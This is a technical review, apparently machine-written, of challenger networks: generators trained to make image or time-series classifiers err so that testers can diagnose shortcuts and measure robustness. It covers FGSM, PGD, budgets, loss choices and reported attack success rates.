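# Challenger networks: models trained to degrade a classifier in order to test its robustness

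## What a challenger network is and what it is meant to find

A challenger network is a model trained to make another model, usually a classifier, perform worse, within limits set beforehand. Its main use is diagnosis. If one kind of change reliably makes the classifier fail, the classifier was probably depending on whatever the change removed. The literature has no agreed name for such models, so "challenger network" here covers what different papers call attack networks, lenses, perturbation generators or adversaries.

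Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, describe a simple case. They trained a network to predict whether a photograph had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, in the hope that it would have to learn what dogs and chairs look like to tell when one is upside down. But some photographs carry a watermark or logo whose lettering shows which way is up, so the network can get the answer from that and learn very little about dogs. The researchers put a second, smaller network in front of the first and trained it to make the task harder, with a penalty for large changes to the picture. It learned to conceal the watermarks, although nobody had told it to look for them.

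### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$ and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. For an image, $x$ is a long list of numbers, one per pixel and colour channel. The output also depends on the classifier's parameters $\theta$, of which there may be millions. Training uses a loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, to score how wrong an answer is, where $y$ is the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

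The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each variable increases. Training takes the gradient with respect to the parameters $\theta$ and adjusts them to lower the loss. One can instead hold the parameters fixed, take the gradient with respect to the image $x$, and adjust the image to raise the loss. The result is a slightly different image on which the same classifier does worse.

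Such an image is the standard kind of adversarial example. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define the term broadly, as an input that someone designs to force a machine learning system into error. The narrower definition adds a distance measure $\mathcal{D}$ and a small number $\epsilon$, and requires $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \leq \epsilon$ between the natural input $x$ and the altered one $x'$, on the assumption that so small a change leaves the true label alone. The change itself is the perturbation, and the limit on it is the budget. (Some methods charge a price for change instead of capping it. "Budget" covers both.)

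### The one-step and the repeated-step attack

The cheapest way to build an adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Every pixel value moves by $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever direction the gradient marks as worse for the classifier.

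Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why this can work even when $\epsilon$ is too small to see. The model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. The total shift therefore grows as images get larger, even though the cap on each pixel stays the same. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so with weights averaging 0.01 in size and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the sum moves by about 10.5. If that sum is the log-odds of one label against another, the odds change by a factor of more than 30,000. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its positive and negative contributions cancel on average.

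Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are linear enough for FGSM to work on them. In their 2014 experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ (on a pixel scale of 0 to 1) made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Networks of that kind misclassified about 1% of clean digits.

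One long step can overshoot where the loss surface bends. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack of its day, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

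Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations that the budget allows. The projection $\Pi$ moves the point back to the nearest allowed one whenever a step leaves the allowed region around $x$. Mądry and colleagues ran this procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but conceded that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that such methods do not reach. AutoAttack, now a common standard test, combines several attacks that also run a new search for each input.

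### Shortcuts, brittle dependencies and weak subgroups

A high error rate under FGSM or PGD shows that a classifier is fragile, but explaining what it was relying on requires the idea of a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts by sorting decision rules according to where they work. Some of the rules that fit the training data also work on fresh data from the same source, and fewer keep working on data from elsewhere. A shortcut is a rule that passes the ordinary test on fresh data from the same source but fails on data from elsewhere.

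Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example of a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners, so the network learned to classify the shapes by their location. It scored well on the ordinary test images, which had the same layout, and fell to random guessing only when the experimenters moved the shapes. They also describe a more worrying case, in which a pneumonia classifier learned to recognise hospitals, for instance from a metal token on the X-ray. By using each hospital's pneumonia rate, it could make decent predictions without learning much about pneumonia, and it performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals.

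A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but that one would not expect to predict it in use. Minderer and colleagues point out that nobody can say which easy features are harmful before knowing what a network will be used for. A dog's eyes, for example, show which way up a photograph is, but they are also a useful thing for a network to learn about. Their definition therefore leaves usefulness out and covers any easily learned feature that predicts the label and lets the network stop learning there. A challenger can find candidates, but deciding whether one is a shortcut requires a person who knows the intended use.

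A brittle dependency is reliance on a feature that a small or irrelevant change can remove or reverse. Most shortcuts are brittle dependencies, such as using a metal token in a chest X-ray to predict lung disease. But some brittle dependencies are not shortcuts. Experiments on non-robust features suggest that a faint pattern can predict the label in unaltered images even though a tiny perturbation can erase it.

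Geirhos and colleagues treat a wide range of failures as symptoms of shortcut learning. That may well be right about causes, but for testing it helps to keep three faults apart:

- **Reliance on an irrelevant cue.** The tester removes or moves the cue, which may take a large edit. A classifier that identifies cows by the grass behind them fails on a cow at the beach.
- **Sensitivity to tiny changes.** The tester searches for the worst perturbation within a small budget, and nobody has to name a cue.
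- **Failure on a subgroup.** The tester alters nothing and counts errors group by group. Geirhos and colleagues cite face recognition systems with high error rates for faces from minority groups. A shortcut that holds for the majority could produce this, but so could a plain shortage of examples.

Finding one of these faults is only weak evidence of the others. For example, the digit classifier that collapsed under FGSM may not have relied on any cue as distinct as a watermark. A challenger limited to small pixel changes tests directly for the second fault. It can expose reliance on an irrelevant cue only if such changes can alter that cue, and it can reveal problems with subgroups only if someone breaks down its successes by group.

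Shortcuts still turn up in recent work. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports planting a single-point cue in the training data of 40 datasets and finding at least 24 clearly affected. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) looks for shortcuts in classifiers of encrypted network traffic. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) studies language-model agents trained to resist malicious instructions. With one such defence, SecAlign, harmless text containing security-related trigger words caused false alarms in 45–65% of cases, compared with 3.3–6.7% for general trigger words. One would expect this pattern if the model had learned to recognise the vocabulary of attacks more than the attacks themselves.

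### A search for each input, or a trained network

FGSM and PGD are per-input attacks: each new image needs its own search, using the target classifier's gradients. A challenger does its searching once, during training. Write $G_\phi$ for the challenger, with parameters $\phi$. Training looks for

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, G_\phi(x), y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad G_\phi(x) - x \in \mathcal{S}$$

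with the target's parameters $\theta$ fixed. Afterwards, one forward pass through $G_\phi$ turns a new input into a perturbed one. This is a learned attack, and at that stage it needs neither the target's gradients nor the target itself. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, note that it can be faster even than FGSM, which needs a forward and a backward pass through the target, as long as the challenger is not much bigger than the target. The watermark-hiding network of Minderer and colleagues had 3.87 million parameters, less than a sixth of the 23.51 million in the network it was working against.

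Speed has a price. A per-input attack may choose a different perturbation for every image, while a challenger has to serve all images with one set of parameters, so on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, G_\phi(x), y)\big] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The shortfall is the amortization gap: the damage a learned attack misses compared with the best perturbation for each input under the same budget.

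That best perturbation usually can't be computed, though, and per-input attacks only approximate it, sometimes badly. In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra (2017) tested an MNIST classifier after 80 rounds of retraining against FGSM. At a budget of 0.2 (on a pixel scale of −1 to 1), a fresh FGSM attack produced an error rate of 13.1%, while a small three-layer attack network produced 100%. The gap probably reflects the weakness of a single gradient step against a classifier hardened on single steps more than the strength of learned attacks in general, but it does show that a learned attack can find failures that a fast per-input attack misses.

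Restricting a challenger to one set of parameters may even help with diagnosis, because its training favours changes that work on many images over those that exploit a quirk of one. Minderer and colleagues believe their network exploits structure that shortcuts share, since it accumulates signal from every training example. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) likewise calls generated perturbations more suitable for analysing a model's vulnerabilities.

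Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) gave an early example in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*. They trained a network to produce one fixed pattern that would fool an image classifier when added to almost any photograph. A bird-like shape appeared in a corner of the pattern, and they suggested that this was because a bird fooled the classifier on the largest number of images. That interpretation rests on looking at the pattern. When they capped the change to each pixel instead of the total change, and used a slightly different classifier, the perturbation spread over the whole image. The pattern therefore probably depends on how the change is limited as well as on the classifier.

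### Names, most of them from 2017

Several groups developed network-based attacks in 2017. Baluja and Fischer introduced "adversarial transformation networks" in March, and Hayes and Danezis introduced "universal adversarial networks" in August, in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*. In December, Poursaeed and colleagues introduced "generative adversarial perturbations", and *NAG* introduced its "network for adversary generation". Hamm and Mehra, who used the term "attack network" or AttNet, noted that others had proposed the idea concurrently.

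Newer papers mostly describe these methods as generative attacks. *NAT* (2025) uses "generator-based", and the review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) uses "generation-based". *GENADA* (2026) trains a network against time-series classifiers and calls it the "attacking model". "Lens" is the term used in work on shortcuts, and *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) discusses lenses and the 2017 generators as related methods.

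All of these differ from a generative adversarial network (GAN), despite the overlap in wording. A GAN's generator learns to make data that a second network cannot tell from real data, whereas a challenger learns to make a classifier err and has to produce realistic data only if its budget requires it.

### A frozen target or a moving one

Researchers use challengers in two settings. In the first they freeze the target and train only the challenger, as in the objective above. This is the setting for diagnosis, since any rise in error is a fact about one particular classifier that anyone can go back and examine. In the second, joint training, the classifier learns too:

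$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, G_\phi(x), y)\big]$$

The aim here is to harden the classifier so that it holds up against the challenger. Mądry and colleagues use the same min-max form but replace $G_\phi$ with a separate search for each input. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an early version in which two networks take turns. One generates adversarial examples, and the other learns to classify both these and the clean originals.

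Results from joint training are harder to interpret as diagnosis, because the version of the classifier that a perturbation fooled may no longer exist a few updates later. In practice, the two uses can mix. The watermark case used joint training to force the first network to learn better features, and the researchers also inspected the second network's edits to see which shortcuts each task allowed.

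### What a threat model has to state

An error rate under attack means little unless we know what the attacker could do. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify. The requirement applies outside security too. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by much the same three attributes.

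The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). In malware detection, the only error of interest is often a malicious program labeled as harmless.

Knowledge here means the attacker's access to the target model. White-box access gives the attacker the model and all its parameters, while black-box access lets the attacker at most send queries and see answers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists up to four grades, adding gray-box in between and no-box for an attacker who cannot query the model. A challenger usually needs white-box access while it trains and none afterwards. If researchers can't access the target's internals, they can train the challenger against a surrogate, an accessible model that stands in for the target, and hope the attack transfers, meaning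 that it also works on a model it was not built on. Transfer can be poor, as with one of Baluja and Fischer's networks, which made the MNIST classifier it trained against give the chosen wrong label 82.5% of the time but succeeded between 7.7% and 28.9% of the time on four other classifiers.

An attacker's capabilities depend mostly on its budget and how much computation it can use. A common budget for images is an $\ell_\infty$ limit, which prevents any pixel value from changing by more than $\epsilon$. Other tasks need other limits. For example, an altered malware program may look completely different but must still do its damage. Carlini and colleagues call small-norm budgets "highly limited" as a representation of real threats, but defend their use by arguing that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. These budgets are even more limiting for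 finding irrelevant cues, because changing each pixel by a few grey levels cannot turn a meadow into a beach.

Testers search for damaging inputs deliberately because random testing is bad at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, which a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching. The aim is to measure robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every perturbation the budget allows. Computing it exactly is usually intractable, so testers run attacks and report the share of inputs still classified correctly. Each successful attack proves a weakness, but a better attack might succeed where one failed, so the reported figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, whether the attack was PGD or a trained challenger.

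## How a challenger is built: its goal, its limits and its learning signal

The basic objective, the highest expected loss that the budget permits, leaves open how a designer enforces the budget. Most published designs fit a fuller version of the formula:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(\theta, x', y) - \beta\,R(x, x')\,\big], \qquad x' = x + B\big(g_\phi(x)\big)$$

Here $g_\phi(x)$ is the challenger's raw output. The function $B$ forces that output inside a hard limit, and $R$ penalizes change, with weight $\beta$. A design that only caps the change sets $\beta$ to zero, and one that only penalizes it uses a $B$ that leaves the output unchanged. Many designs also replace the loss $L$ with another goal, such as pushing the classifier towards a particular wrong label. These choices affect which weaknesses a challenger finds, so anyone using its successes to diagnose the classifier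 needs to know them.

### One training step with a frozen target

*GENADA*, the 2026 attack on time-series classifiers, makes a convenient example because it has only two labels and a simple cap. One training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of 64 series and run them through the challenger to get its raw outputs.
2. Apply the cap by computing $\delta = \epsilon \tanh(g_\phi(x))$. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so no value in the series can move by more than $\epsilon$. Add $\delta$ to the series.
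3. Run the altered series through the classifier and compute its loss with the labels swapped. A low loss now means that the classifier is giving the wrong answer.
4. Compute gradients backwards, from the loss through the classifier to the altered series, and from there through the tanh to the challenger's parameters.
5. Adjust $\phi$ to lower the swapped-label loss, and leave $\theta$ alone.

Freezing the classifier doesn't take it out of the calculation. As Baluja and Fischer point out, the error derivatives still pass through its weights on their way to the challenger. By the chain rule,

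$$\nabla_\phi L = \Big(\frac{\partial x'}{\partial \phi}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)$$

The factor on the right is the gradient that FGSM uses. Challenger training turns this gradient into a small change in $\phi$ and adds up these changes over the training set, so it favours perturbations that work on many inputs.

After training, *GENADA* replaces tanh with the sign function, which moves every value by exactly $\epsilon$. The sign function can't be used during training because it is flat almost everywhere and so passes no gradient back.

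Training a challenger can take much less time than training its target. Baluja and Fischer attacked a classifier of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained each challenger for 6,400 steps of 20 images, about a tenth of one pass through the training set. This took hours, compared with weeks for the target. *NAG* trained its challengers on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten per class, and they stopped improving after 60 to 70 passes.

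### Which error to aim for

The obvious goal, raising the cross-entropy on the correct label, trains the challenger almost entirely to worsen answers that are already wrong. If the classifier gives probability $p$ to the correct label of an altered image, the gradient of $-\ln p$ with respect to that label's score (the number that the classifier computes before converting scores to probabilities) has size $1-p$. The gradient therefore has size 0.01 for an image that the classifier still gets right with $p = 0.99$, and 0.99 for one that it already gets wrong with $p = 0.01$.

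Poursaeed and colleagues instead minimize $-\ln(-\ln p)$, the negative logarithm of the cross-entropy. *NAG* minimizes $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of whatever label the classifier gave to the clean image, so it needs no true labels at all. Working out the same gradient for each goal gives these pulls:

| Probability still on the original label | Cross-entropy | Logarithm of cross-entropy | *NAG*'s loss |
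|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

Poursaeed and colleagues report only that their version gave good results, but the arithmetic suggests why. Researchers usually score these attacks by fooling rate, the share of inputs whose predicted label changes, and a label can only change once. Both revised goals concentrate on the images that have not changed yet. (The fooling rate also counts images that go from one wrong label to another, so it is not quite the same as the error rate.)

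A challenger can also cause errors by pushing the classifier toward the label that had the lowest predicted probability for the clean image. Poursaeed and colleagues found that this worked about as well as lowering the probability of the true label. For a targeted attack, they use the same formula but replace the least likely label with a chosen one.

Baluja and Fischer train their challenger to make the classifier rank a chosen label first and keep all the others in their original order. For example, suppose the classifier gives a handwritten 3 the probabilities 0.7 for "3", 0.2 for "8" and 0.1 for "7", and the chosen label is "7". They replace the 0.1 with 1.5 times the highest probability, which is 1.05, and rescale the three values to add up to 1. The challenger then learns to push the classifier's output towards 0.54 for "7", 0.36 for "3" and 0.10 for "8". When the classifier assigned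 the chosen label to an altered digit, the original label came second more than 91% of the time.

The choice of goal matters a lot for diagnosis. An untargeted goal equally rewards removing evidence for the right label and adding evidence for a wrong one, while a targeted goal mostly rewards adding evidence for the chosen label. The ImageNet patterns that Poursaeed and colleagues trained towards a chosen label contained shapes that resembled that label's objects. A pattern trained towards "soccer ball" therefore gives a clue to what the classifier accepts as a soccer ball, but it reveals much less about what the classifier relied on when it correctly recognised a dog.

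A challenger's goal can be defined without labels. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) trains a challenger against a publicly available encoder, a network that turns images into lists of features for other people's classifiers to use. The attacker picks a "threat image", and the challenger learns to alter other images so that the encoder gives them features similar to those of the threat image. Any weakness it finds is in the encoder, and a given classifier that uses the encoder may or may not share it.

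### Caps, prices and tests of realism

There are several ways to enforce a cap. Poursaeed and colleagues multiply the whole perturbation by

$$\min\!\Big(1,\; \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert g_\phi(x)\rVert_p}\Big)$$

which shrinks it evenly until its norm is within the limit. For the $\ell_2$ norm (the square root of the summed squared changes) this gives the nearest allowed perturbation, so it is a true projection onto the set of allowed changes. For an $\ell_\infty$ cap on each pixel it is stricter than it has to be. If one pixel has a raw change of 40, the others have 10 and the cap is 10, rescaling cuts the others to 2.5. The true projection clips each pixel separately and leaves them at 10. Clipping has its own drawback in training, which is that a clipped pixel passes back no gradient. The tanh function in *GENADA* and *NAG* is a compromise: it limits each value separately and still passes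 back some gradient near the limit.

The choice of norm determines what kind of edit the challenger can make. Poursaeed and colleagues used an $\ell_2$ limit of 2,000 and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 10, both on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the $\ell_2$ limit allows the challenger to change 400 values by 100 each, enough to repaint a patch 11 or 12 pixels wide. The $\ell_\infty$ limit forbids changes that large but allows all 150,528 values to move by 10, which would exceed the $\ell_2$ limit because the norm of that change is about 3,880. This probably explains much of why their bird-like shape appeared under the $\ell_2$ limit and a spread-out texture under the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

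Baluja and Fischer penalize squared change to the input, with weight $\beta$, but set no cap on it. With one of their convolutional designs for handwritten digits, lowering $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.005 and then to 0.001 raised the success rate from 66.6% to 82.5% and 91.4%, but the digits looked less like the originals. With $\beta$ at 0.01, they found no 0 that the challenger could get classified as a 1, though it could do this at both lower values. Someone who had tried only 0.01 might have concluded that the classifier was safe from this confusion.

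A penalty on perturbation size also doesn't guarantee a small perturbation for any single image. Poursaeed and colleagues objected that some perturbations might be large enough to detect. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) penalizes only the amount by which a perturbation's size exceeds a threshold $c$ that the user picks, using the term $\max(0, \lVert g_\phi(x)\rVert_2 - c)$.

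Their method, AdvGAN, also encourages realism by training a second network, the discriminator, to tell altered images from real ones. The challenger is penalized when the discriminator succeeds, so its full objective has three terms, for fooling the classifier, fooling the discriminator and keeping the alterations small. On MNIST digits, with the same cap of 0.3 on the change to each pixel, the full version succeeded 98.3% of the time. The success rate was 91.1% without the discriminator and 86.2% with a plain $\ell_2$ penalty similar to Baluja and Fischer's.

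It is odd that an extra requirement would raise the success rate, since it cannot make a better attack available. The gain must come from how the training went or how the terms were weighted. Poursaeed and colleagues also added a discriminator, while training universal patterns, but got worse results, so the benefit probably depends on the setup.

The human study of whether AdvGAN's images look real can't separate the effect of the discriminator from the effect of the cap on perturbation size. Xiao and colleagues showed 50 online workers original images paired with their altered versions, and the workers picked the altered one as more realistic in 49.4% of 500 choices. But the perturbations had an $\ell_\infty$ cap of 0.01, and people would have struggled to spot changes that small from almost any attack.

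A discriminator could in principle accept a large edit, such as a different background, as long as the result looked natural. That would suit a search for irrelevant cues much better than a small cap on the size of the edit. AdvGAN gives up most of this freedom because it also penalizes large changes. *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data* (2026) sets a looser limit. It copies a generator that already produces realistic skeleton data, then trains the copy to lower a frozen classifier's accuracy while staying close to the output of the frozen original. The copy generates its samples from scratch, so there is no real input to compare them with, and the change has to be defined as the difference between the two generators.

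### How the price shapes the diagnosis

A small linear example shows how far a penalty can distort what a challenger appears to find. Suppose that a classifier's score for the correct label is $x_1 + 3x_2$, and the challenger lowers the two features by $d_1$ and $d_2$. The penalty is 5 times the squared pixel change. If each feature is a single pixel, the challenger maximizes

$$d_1 + 3d_2 - 5\,(d_1^2 + d_2^2)$$

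Setting the derivatives to zero gives $d_1 = 1/10 = 0.1$ and $d_2 = 3/10 = 0.3$. The squared changes are 0.01 and 0.09, so $x_2$ accounts for 90% of the total. A reader of a map of the edits would correctly conclude that the classifier relies mostly on $x_2$.

Now let $x_2$ be the average of nine pixels. To lower $x_2$ by $d$, the challenger lowers all nine pixels by $d$, and the penalty applies to each change. Its gain from $x_2$ is $3d - 45d^2$, which is largest at $d = 1/30$. The total squared change on $x_2$ is then $9 \times (1/30)^2 = 0.01$, the same as on $x_1$. Each feature accounts for half of the challenger's squared change and lowers the score by 0.1. The classifier's weight on $x_2$ is still 3, but the two features now look equally important.

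More generally, if a feature has weight $w$ and is the average of $m$ pixels, a challenger under this kind of penalty uses that feature to lower the score by an amount proportional to $w^2/m$. It therefore tends to detect reliance on compact cues and miss reliance on cues that cover a wide area, such as a background, even when the classifier depends more on the wide ones.

A cap on each pixel gives a different picture. With a cap of 0.1, every pixel moves by 0.1:

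| Limit | Size of $x_2$ | $x_2$'s share of squared change | Fall in score through $x_1$ | Fall in score through $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price on squared change | one pixel | 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Price on squared change | average of nine | 50% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cap of 0.1 per pixel | one pixel | 50% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Cap of 0.1 per pixel | average of nine | 90% | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Under the cap, the fall in the score accurately reflects the weights, whatever the size of the feature. But the map of edits no longer shows the weights, because every pixel has changed by the same amount and the larger feature covers more pixels. Replacing the penalty with a hard $\ell_2$ limit would not help, because for a linear score the best perturbation points in the same direction under both, so the split between the features stays the same.

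The bias towards compact cues comes from the penalty, so it should carry over to real classifiers, even though they are not linear and their features are rarely simple averages of pixels.

### What the network is able to change

A challenger can only make changes that its architecture can express. One limit is its receptive field, the area of the input that can affect a given output pixel. In a network with five layers of 3-by-3 filters and no downsampling, each output pixel depends on an 11-by-11 area of the input. Such a network could smear a logo, but it could not exploit a classifier that tells stars from moons by their position, because it could not move a shape from one corner of the image to another.

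In networks that shrink the image and then enlarge it, each output pixel can depend on a much larger area of the input. Poursaeed and colleagues tried two networks of this kind, a U-Net and a ResNet generator. The U-Net has extra connections that carry fine detail past the shrinking, but the ResNet generator did better in most of their experiments.

A challenger's output format also limits what it can do. The challenger in *The Power of Many* (2025) produces a single-channel map. If the same map is applied to red, green and blue, it can lighten or darken a spot but can't introduce a new colour, so it would be hard for the challenger to find a classifier's reliance on colour.

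Baluja and Fischer's ImageNet experiments show how much the form of a challenger's output can matter. They trained five challengers for each of four target labels against one classifier, Inception ResNet v2. Three redrew the whole image, and two produced a perturbation to add to it. With "volcano" as the target, the three that redrew the image succeeded on 87.3% to 91.1% of images. The two that added a perturbation succeeded on 0.2% and 0.0%, although the researchers had used "volcano" as their only test case when choosing the training settings. A tester with only the perturbation type would have missed the weakness that the other three exposed.

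The designs also differed in where they changed the image. Both networks that added a perturbation placed nearly the same pattern on every photograph. One of them, whose final layer had a separate weight for each pixel and channel, drew a faint soccer ball in the same place each time. The three networks that redrew the image altered each photograph differently. They tended to change edges and fine texture, for instance around a dog's face, and to leave smooth areas such as the sky alone.

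Baluja and Fischer attribute the location of the edits to a limitation of their convolutional networks, which cannot reproduce sharp edges exactly. The networks incur a reconstruction penalty around edges in any case, and adversarial changes there add little to it. The location of an edit can therefore reflect the challenger's weaknesses instead of the classifier's, so it does not establish that the classifier relies on the texture of dogs' faces.

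Giving the challengers more information about the target made little difference in Baluja and Fischer's digit experiments. When they fed the challengers activations from the classifier's second-to-last layer along with the image, some success rates rose slightly and others fell slightly. With $\beta = 0.005$, for example, the design that had reached 82.5% without the activations reached 81.0% with them.

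For time series, *GENADA* reports a fairly stable ranking of challenger architectures. The best were PatchTST, a transformer, and S4, a model built for long sequences. The weakest were an LSTM, which reads a series one step at a time, and a residual convolutional network. This would fit the idea that drawing on a wide stretch of the series helps, but the architectures differ in many other ways, and the experiments did not isolate its effect.

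### One pattern, many patterns or a new one for each input

A universal challenger produces one perturbation for all inputs. Poursaeed and colleagues feed their network fixed random noise instead of an image, so it always returns the same pattern. An input-specific challenger receives the image and can tailor the perturbation to it. In principle, an input-specific challenger should always do at least as well as a universal one, since it could learn to ignore the image and return the best universal pattern.

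In their experiments, tailoring the perturbation to each image did not always raise the fooling rate. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 10, the rate rose from 82.7% to 98.3% on Inception-v3 and from 80.1% to 84.1% on VGG-19, but fell from 83.7% to 80.8% on VGG-16. VGG-16 itself cannot explain the drop, because the tailoring challenger could also have produced the universal pattern. The drop is part of the amortization gap and comes from the challenger's training or architecture.

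*GENADA* proves a theorem that bounds that gap in terms of two quantities: how closely the network can approximate the best perturbation for each input, and how far training stops short of the best parameters. The proof assumes that a large enough network can approximate the best perturbation arbitrarily well for every input, which may be optimistic. Two nearly identical inputs can have very different best perturbations, for instance when two wrong labels are about equally easy to reach, and a smooth network cannot reproduce such a jump.

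Tailoring the perturbation to each image helps more when the goal is a chosen label. Across ten randomly chosen target labels, universal perturbations made Inception-v3 give the chosen label for 52.0% of images on average, and tailored ones did so for 89.1%. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* argues for tailored perturbations because images vary too much for a single perturbation to deceive a system on all of them. That is a fair point about targeted attacks, but in untargeted attacks, a universal perturbation that changes the label of 80% of photographs is close to what a tailored attack achieves on some classifiers.

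A universal pattern simplifies diagnosis because there is only one pattern to examine. But *NAG* reports that repeated runs of older search methods kept finding nearly the same pattern, which proved that a weakness existed but revealed little about any others. *NAG* therefore trains a network that turns a list of ten random numbers into a universal pattern. Each new list gives a new pattern, so the network represents a distribution of patterns.

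Such a network could ignore the random numbers and return the same effective pattern every time. To discourage this, *NAG* includes a diversity term. During training, it adds two different patterns to the same image, runs both versions through the classifier and rewards the network when the output probabilities differ. Over 100 samples per classifier, the fooling rate had a standard deviation of only 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points, so the variety didn't produce many ineffective patterns. But the term measures variety in the classifier's outputs, so it gives no reward when two patterns exploit unrelated cues but lead to the same wrong label. It could give a large reward when patterns exploit a single cue but lead to several wrong labels.

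*The Power of Many* varies the target instead of the output. The classifier gets new random weights at the start of every pass through the data and keeps them until the next. The challenger can't adapt to one set of weights, so the paper argues that it has to learn patterns that belong to the data. The description implies that the classifier is never trained. If so, it has learned nothing about the labels, and the challenger's patterns may have little to do with them. Either way, a success would not be a finding about one particular classifier, but this isn't a drawback because the method is meant for producing training data.

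### Success rates, early and recent

The main results of 2017 and 2018 against undefended classifiers were as follows:

| Source | Output | Target and limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baluja and Fischer | Redrawn image | Inception ResNet v2, price on squared change | Chosen wrong label, 56.6–92.1% |
| Baluja and Fischer | Added perturbation | Same | Chosen wrong label, 0.0–85.6% |
| Poursaeed and colleagues | One universal pattern | VGG-16, VGG-19 and Inception-v3, $\ell_\infty$ limit of 10 out of 255 | Any changed label, 80.1–83.7% |
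| Poursaeed and colleagues | New perturbation for each image | Same | Any changed label, 80.8–98.3% |
| *NAG* | Sampled universal patterns | Seven ImageNet classifiers, $\ell_\infty$ limit of 10 out of 255 | Any changed label, 77.6–96.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues | New perturbation for each image | Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes), $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8 out of 255 | Chosen wrong label, 99.3% |

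The rows are not a ranking, because the targets and limits differ and forcing a chosen wrong label is harder than changing the label at all. Comparisons within each paper are more informative. For universal patterns, the usual comparison was with an earlier method that builds the pattern up image by image. *NAG* beat that method on five of the six classifiers with available figures and lost narrowly on VGG-16 (77.6% against 78.3%). Under the $\ell_2$ limit, the method of Poursaeed and colleagues beat it on VGG-16 and VGG-19 but lost on ResNet-152 (79.5% against 88.5%).

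AdvGAN's success rate dropped sharply against classifiers that had trained on adversarial examples. Xiao and colleagues trained it against an undefended classifier, then tested its images on hardened versions, where between 5.6% and 29.5% succeeded. FGSM and a slower optimization attack mostly did worse under the same conditions. This is a weak test of the defences, as the researchers acknowledge, because the attacker did not know about them. They also ran AdvGAN with full access against a hardened MNIST classifier that Mądry and colleagues had published. It cut accuracy to 88.9%, compared with 93.7% for PGD, the standard search, so as of 2018 a learned attack could still find failures that PGD had missed.

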